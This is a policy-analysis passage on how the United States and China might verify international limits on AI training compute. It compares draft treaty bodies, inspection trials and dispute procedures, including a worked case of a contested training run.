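Both teams could begin with an open model, which anyone can download, so neither would have to share secrets. Surprise alerts during the drills would test whether someone competent answers the phone. Making a real report would be a harder test, because a government would have to admit something embarrassing that its rival might not have discovered.

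A company in a third country could volunteer some racks of chips in its data centre for a joint American and Chinese team to inspect. A separate group would plant forbidden training runs on them and keep a sealed list of those runs. At the end, everyone could open the list and check the team's findings against it, whereas it took an invasion to find out whether the inspectors in Iraq had been right.

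The sample sizes come from a simple calculation. If the inspectors' true detection rate were only 90 per cent, their chance of catching all 29 planted violations would be 0.9^29, or just under 5 per cent. A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that the rate is higher. If the governments wanted to allow one miss, they would need 46 planted violations instead. Similarly, a method that wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean checks would have only about a one in twenty chance of getting through 299 of them without a false alarm.

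These figures assume that the checks are independent and resemble real inspections. The formula that worked in Nevada failed badly in Alaska, so a method that passes on one company's Nvidia chips should have to pass again on Chinese chips in another building. The host should also have its own experts try to extract secrets through the inspection equipment, and any leak should count as a failure.

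The last stage needs findings against both governments, because a body that has always cleared everyone has not shown what happens when it finds a fault. Minor errors should provide enough findings. Hafemeister reports that in the INF Treaty's early years, the Soviet Union corrected mistakes in its declared data and changed how it moved missiles after American complaints. An AI inspectorate could expect similar errors in lists of chips. If one side made none, the governments could extend the stage rather than invent a breach.

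Each stage should also have a deadline, or the trials could become a way to avoid an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union took about eight months to get from a joint statement in December 1987 to the first measured explosion. Six months for each AI stage would be demanding but reasonable. The governments could repeat a failed stage once before they would have to change the method.

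## Judging the proposed AI verification bodies

Trials can show that an inspection method works, but an organisation would still have to run the inspections and deal with the findings. Researchers have drafted two treaties in enough detail to show who would vote on what. Less detailed proposals include a data centre under joint control, a commission of the two governments, a certifier of national rules, and bigger roles for the UN or a new organisation in Shanghai. None fully explains who would settle the dispute if the accused government denied a finding.

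### A council of two

The most detailed text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. The treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Owners would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared building open to inspectors.

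An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would run the coalition of member states. It would set policy and the budget, appoint the director and decide whether a member had broken the rules. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, receive each country's register of chips and propose technical changes. The Council could act only if both governments agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues modelled the Council on the atomic agency's board, where other governments can outvote the accused, but on the Council the accused might hold half the votes.

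Washington and Beijing would find this easier to accept than a body in which other countries could outvote them. They would not have to rely on the technical body, since each would run its own verification effort alongside it. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve any run in the middle range in writing. But they would have no deadline, and a company's government could appeal only to the same two powers. A quarrel between Washington and Beijing could therefore keep a French company waiting for months. The two powers could also amend the treaty for every member without the others' consent.

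The technical body would have to pass everything it received or produced to both governments, unfiltered. Neither government could then accuse the staff of hiding something from it. But the rule would also discourage people from telling the staff anything. If American intelligence told the technical body about a hidden data centre in China, the staff would have to forward the tip to Beijing. They would also have to forward a report from a Chinese engineer, even though the draft offers informants anonymity and asylum. They could leave out the engineer's name, but the details might still identify the engineer. Scher and colleagues do not explain whether the duty to share information or the duty to protect informants comes first.

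The draft's strictest inspections are challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, with up to 20 a year in each country. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China, the two countries best able to build the forbidden model, could therefore each veto a search of their own territory, while no other member could.

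Scher and colleagues do not say where the body would be based. Appointing or dismissing the director and approving the budget would all require consensus, so a single government could not remove the director but could block the next appointment or the budget. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and first surrender or disable all its large chip clusters. A great power would probably find it easier to stay in and stop complying. The draft sets out gradual steps, from a joint declaration through yearly confidential disclosures to the full treaty, but it gives no dates or criteria for moving from one step to the next.

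### Fifteen votes instead of two

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. In 2024, a UN advisory body did not recommend a new agency yet, but thought one with powers to verify and enforce might become necessary. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, shows what such an agency might look like.

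The treaty would set the same limits on training as the other MIRI draft, but it would set up an International Superintelligence Agency. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France would have permanent seats on the agency's 15-member Executive Council, and the member states would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Eight votes would be enough to order a challenge inspection, and no member would have a veto. Appointing or recalling the director would take two-thirds of the votes.

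The agency would also be more discreet. It would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it decided that a run broke the treaty, in which case it would give every member enough information to judge the case. A company could start a medium-sized run if the agency had not replied within 30 days, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked.

An agency like this has a better chance of catching a cheat than the two-member council, since the accused could not stop an inspection alone. For the same reason, it would be much harder to persuade the United States and China to join. Washington would have to let a foreign majority send inspectors into American laboratories, and Beijing would face two American allies in permanent seats. The agency's Council would also decide disputed technical findings by political vote, with no independent panel to advise it.

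Members would pay on a scale based on UN dues. The UN scale for 2025–27 assigns about 42 per cent of the total to the United States and China together, so either could cause a crisis by not paying. The draft names Geneva for a review conference every three years but doesn't say where the agency would be based. Members would have 120 days to move all their large clusters into declared buildings, which leaves no time for trials. The drafters advise against smaller first steps because they think the danger is already out of hand, but governments would then have to trust an agency that had never inspected anything.

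### A jointly controlled data centre

Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford University, described the options for verification without drafting a treaty or taking a position on whether AI needs an international institution. A rival state or an international body could check what a country's data centres are doing (direct verification) or check the country's own regulator (indirect verification). Teams of experts from other states could also do the checking. Governments would probably prefer to inspect others directly but be inspected indirectly, since each wants good information and wants to protect its own secrets.

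One proposal suggests putting a jointly verified data centre, where software would check sensitive records, in a neutral country. Both rival governments would control who and what goes in or out, and each might keep the right to wipe the machines if someone attacked the building. Having several such centres in different countries would stop any one host from extracting favours by threatening to close its centre. The proposal considers location more thoroughly than either MIRI draft does.

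Harack and colleagues also come closest to describing a neutral fact-finder. If the software raised an alarm or a government challenged a result, human assessors could examine parts of the data inside the building and send out only a yes or no for each question. To keep what they had seen secret, the assessors might then be banned from working for any state or major AI company for some years. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation, though Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations.

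However, the accused government would have to approve what the assessors saw, so it could still refuse. Harack and colleagues also do not settle who would appoint the assessors or what would follow from a "no". The scheme covers only computers that a government has placed under it, so it could not by itself find a training run at a secret site.

### A commission or a certifier

The closest thing to a bilateral commission today is the US–China dialogue with its incident channel. After the September summit, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree* that some experts valued these steps because working groups could keep problems from escalating. The two countries could also use regular commission meetings to exchange the yearly disclosures that Scher and colleagues suggest for their second stage, including the location and size of their data centres. But like the commission under the ABM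 Treaty, this one would have no way to settle a dispute if one side denied the other's accusation.

Certification would avoid inspecting companies. In one version that Harack and colleagues describe, an international organisation would judge whether each country had written agreed AI standards into its own law. Aviation, shipping and finance have similar arrangements. The United States and China have both accepted one of these, the Financial Action Task Force, which sends experts from other governments to review a country's defences against money laundering. It reviewed the United States in 2016 and China in 2019.

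The American review criticised how easily people could hide who owned a company. Partly in response, Congress passed a law on this in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025. This suggests that a certifier can change a great power's laws, but that the change may not last.

A certificate would also reveal little about any particular training run. A country could have excellent rules for its companies and still run a secret military project. The International Organization for Standardization, which has both American and Chinese members, has published a standard for how organisations should manage AI, but private auditors issue the certificates, and they don't count training operations. Certification would be useful for routine safety rules, but it wouldn't prove that a government was keeping to a limit.

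### The UN and Shanghai

The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI is meant to summarise evidence on non-military AI and cannot inspect anything. Even so, the United States voted against the panel's members when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, and US diplomats called the panel an overreach.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization is past the proposal stage. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with African and Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign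 Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States has not joined.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Neither this list nor the ministry's summary includes inspections or rulings on disputes. Members could add them later, but Washington would be very unlikely to send evidence about its laboratories to a Shanghai-based organisation whose members include Russia and Iran.

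The organisation does give smaller countries a voice, which the two-member council would not. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as arguing at the launch that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. Countries that would have to submit their training runs to American and Chinese inspectors could make the same objection to the council.

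The table rates how much each proposal, as it stands, would help make the proposed body credible to both Washington and Beijing. "Silent" means the proposal does not address the matter.

| Proposal | Mandate | Deciders | Inspectors | Evidence | Seat | Protection | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-member council (Scher and colleagues) | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Silent | Poor | Mixed |
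| Fifteen-member agency (*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*) | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Silent | Mixed | Poor |
| Joint data centre (Harack and colleagues) | Mixed | Silent | Mixed | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
| Bilateral commission | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor | Mixed |
| Certifier of national rules | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Silent | Silent | Mixed |
| UN scientific panel | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Poor |
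| World AI Cooperation Organization | Poor | Silent | Silent | Silent | Poor | Silent | Poor |

The inspectors column has no "good" because nobody has worked out where to find enough qualified people whom both sides would accept. Both MIRI drafts let the accuser and the accused approve the members of a challenge team. This is fair if they approve a list in advance, but it makes stalling easy if they don't. The bilateral commission gets a "good" for its seat because meetings can alternate between capitals or use any third city. The two "good" marks for evidence are for systems that are still only planned.

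### Why neither government wants one yet

Some prominent Chinese scientists support verification in principle. At a meeting in Venice in 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including the Tsinghua University computer scientist Andrew Yao, urged governments to support research on how to verify AI safety commitments. A similar group, again including Yao, met in Shanghai in July 2025 and called for red lines that countries could verify. The scientists' joint statements do not commit Beijing, and they leave open who would inspect whom.

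Chinese writing on nuclear weapons suggests that Beijing may resist a full register of its chips. Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua, has argued that uncertainty about the size of China's small arsenal helps protect it, because an attacker cannot be sure of destroying every missile. A government with fewer advanced chips than its rival could reason the same way. A full register would show Washington how well its export controls were working and which data centres mattered most. Beijing might therefore accept rules on testing and incident reports long before it accepted a count of its chips.

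American officials have objected more openly. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. But a day earlier Trump had proposed using AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons, so the administration objects to outsiders controlling American AI rather than to verification as such.

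The United States also has few limits to verify. After the September 2026 summit, Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and pointed to the Justice Department as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). A president who does not want to restrict American companies has little reason to let Chinese inspectors check whether they obey restrictions.

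Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University have argued that restrictions meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands are hard to enforce and make society more fragile, because everyone comes to depend on a few controlled systems. They would put the effort into defences such as better cybersecurity. This argument is stronger against a council of two governments that licenses everybody else's training than against a body that checks a few agreed limits. Better defences also would not stop Washington and Beijing from suspecting each other.

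Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would require the United States to give up its lead in AI, could expose secrets, and currently has no political support. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting if there is even a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction. A reader who thinks the chance is one in a million would reject the treaty no matter how well the inspections worked. Better institutional design can make cheating or leaks less likely, but it cannot settle the disagreement over how likely extinction is.

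### One disputed run, two designs

Suppose both countries have joined one of the MIRI treaties. An inspector reports that a declared American data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has spent five days training an undeclared model. At half their maximum speed, the chips would have performed about 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the limit. The United States replies that the chips were answering customers' questions.

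The early steps are the same in both drafts. China notifies the United States, the director and the Council. The United States has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. After that, the drafts differ.

| Step | Deadline | Two-member council | Fifteen-member agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | 36 hours | US replies | US replies |
| Explain | 5 days | US denies it | US denies it |
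| Approve a challenge inspection | None | 2 of 2 votes | 8 of 15 votes |
| Open the site | 24 hours after approval | US must also accept the team | US must also accept the team |
| Find a violation | None | 2 of 2 votes | 8 votes if all 15 take part |
| Impose penalties | None | 2 of 2 votes | 8 votes if all 15 take part |

Under the two-member council, the case can stall on the fifth day. The technical body will already have sent the inspector's report to Washington, so American officials know what evidence they have to answer. The United States can veto a decision by the technical body to test the records again, and it can also veto a challenge inspection. China then asks the Council to find a violation, and the vote is one to one. Scher and colleagues hoped that short deadlines would persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting on their own, but they set no deadline for the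 ruling.

The fifteen-member agency can do more because it has a right to continuous checks at declared sites, so it can ask the company for records of the customer traffic and rerun the work. If it cannot get enough assurance about what the chips are doing now, it can require the operator to switch them off. Switching them off is a sensible interim step because it protects other countries without first declaring anyone guilty, but it does not settle what happened during the five days.

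Only the Council can rule on a complaint, and the votes may follow alliances. If China brought a complaint that Russia supported and the United States, Britain and France opposed, it would need the votes of six of the ten elected members. If each elected member were equally likely to vote either way, the complaint would succeed 38 per cent of the time. A complaint by the United States against China, with the same alliances, would need only five of those votes and would succeed 62 per cent of the time. That difference has nothing to do with the strength of the evidence, and Beijing would surely notice it before signing. The accused may also vote, and six members could prevent any decision by staying away, since the Council needs ten present.

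If the complaint succeeds, the Council can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, and can call for sanctions, but it cannot take the chips by force. If the United States refused, the other members would have to decide whether to confront it.

Both drafts also let members bypass the deadlock in a dangerous way. Under both, anyone who trains above the limit without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A member with "credible evidence" of this may take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes, as a last resort. No court or panel has to find the evidence credible first. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, and in the two-member version the attacker can veto the review's conclusion. Members promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but the United States would be unlikely to keep that promise if China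 bombed a data centre in Nevada over a charge that Washington denied.

Governments can use force without a treaty's permission, and the drafters argue that spelling out the conditions for using it makes misuse less likely. That might be true when a small state is caught openly building something banned. But if two nuclear powers disagree about the facts, the clause lets one of them use its own reading of a disputed log as legal grounds to attack the other.

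A neutral panel would fill much of the gap. In this case, five specialists whom both governments had approved in advance could have ten days to determine whether the chips had performed more than 10^24 training operations. They would decide by majority, using evidence from two independent tests, and send their finding to every member on day 15. The United States could still reject the finding and veto a penalty in the two-member council. But it could no longer prevent a finding, and China could show other governments the panel's finding instead of only its own suspicion.

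### Whether the timetable can keep up

Even fifteen days may be too slow. At the same speed, the data centre in the example could complete a run of 10^24 operations in just over two days. By the time the United States had to explain anything, the company would have the finished model and could have copied it elsewhere. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 23 days, so an early alarm could still stop the run. The panel's deadline matters less than an automatic power to pause the chips within hours.

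The limits would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 after a little over four years, few enough that developers would need no approval. After five years, 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in about six days.

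Progress may also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed to about a seventh. Both drafts try to prevent such jumps by banning research into better methods. That ban would be much harder to check than a limit on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers could make the next discovery. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to interview, but they accept that small secret projects might escape notice.

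In both drafts, the director can tighten a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Approval takes a majority in the fifteen-member agency, while in the two-member council one veto restores the old limit. A government that has just found a more efficient way to train AI models could therefore use its veto to keep a limit that no longer restrains it.

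The equipment will also take time to develop. In 2025 Harack and colleagues estimated that five years of serious effort would make it possible to verify detailed rules on what data centres compute. If the United States and China began in January 2027, they would have a working system at the start of 2032 by that estimate. Scher and colleagues cited forecasts in 2025 with median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI that can automate AI research. Such AI could make progress much faster than the past trend.

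A verification body could start sooner with agreements that are easier to verify. Harack and colleagues thought that governments could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project and, with some political limits, agreements to share knowledge of AI risks. Neither kind of agreement would cap AI training. A cap would require governments to start with human inspectors and chip counts, and to revise the numbers at least once a year.
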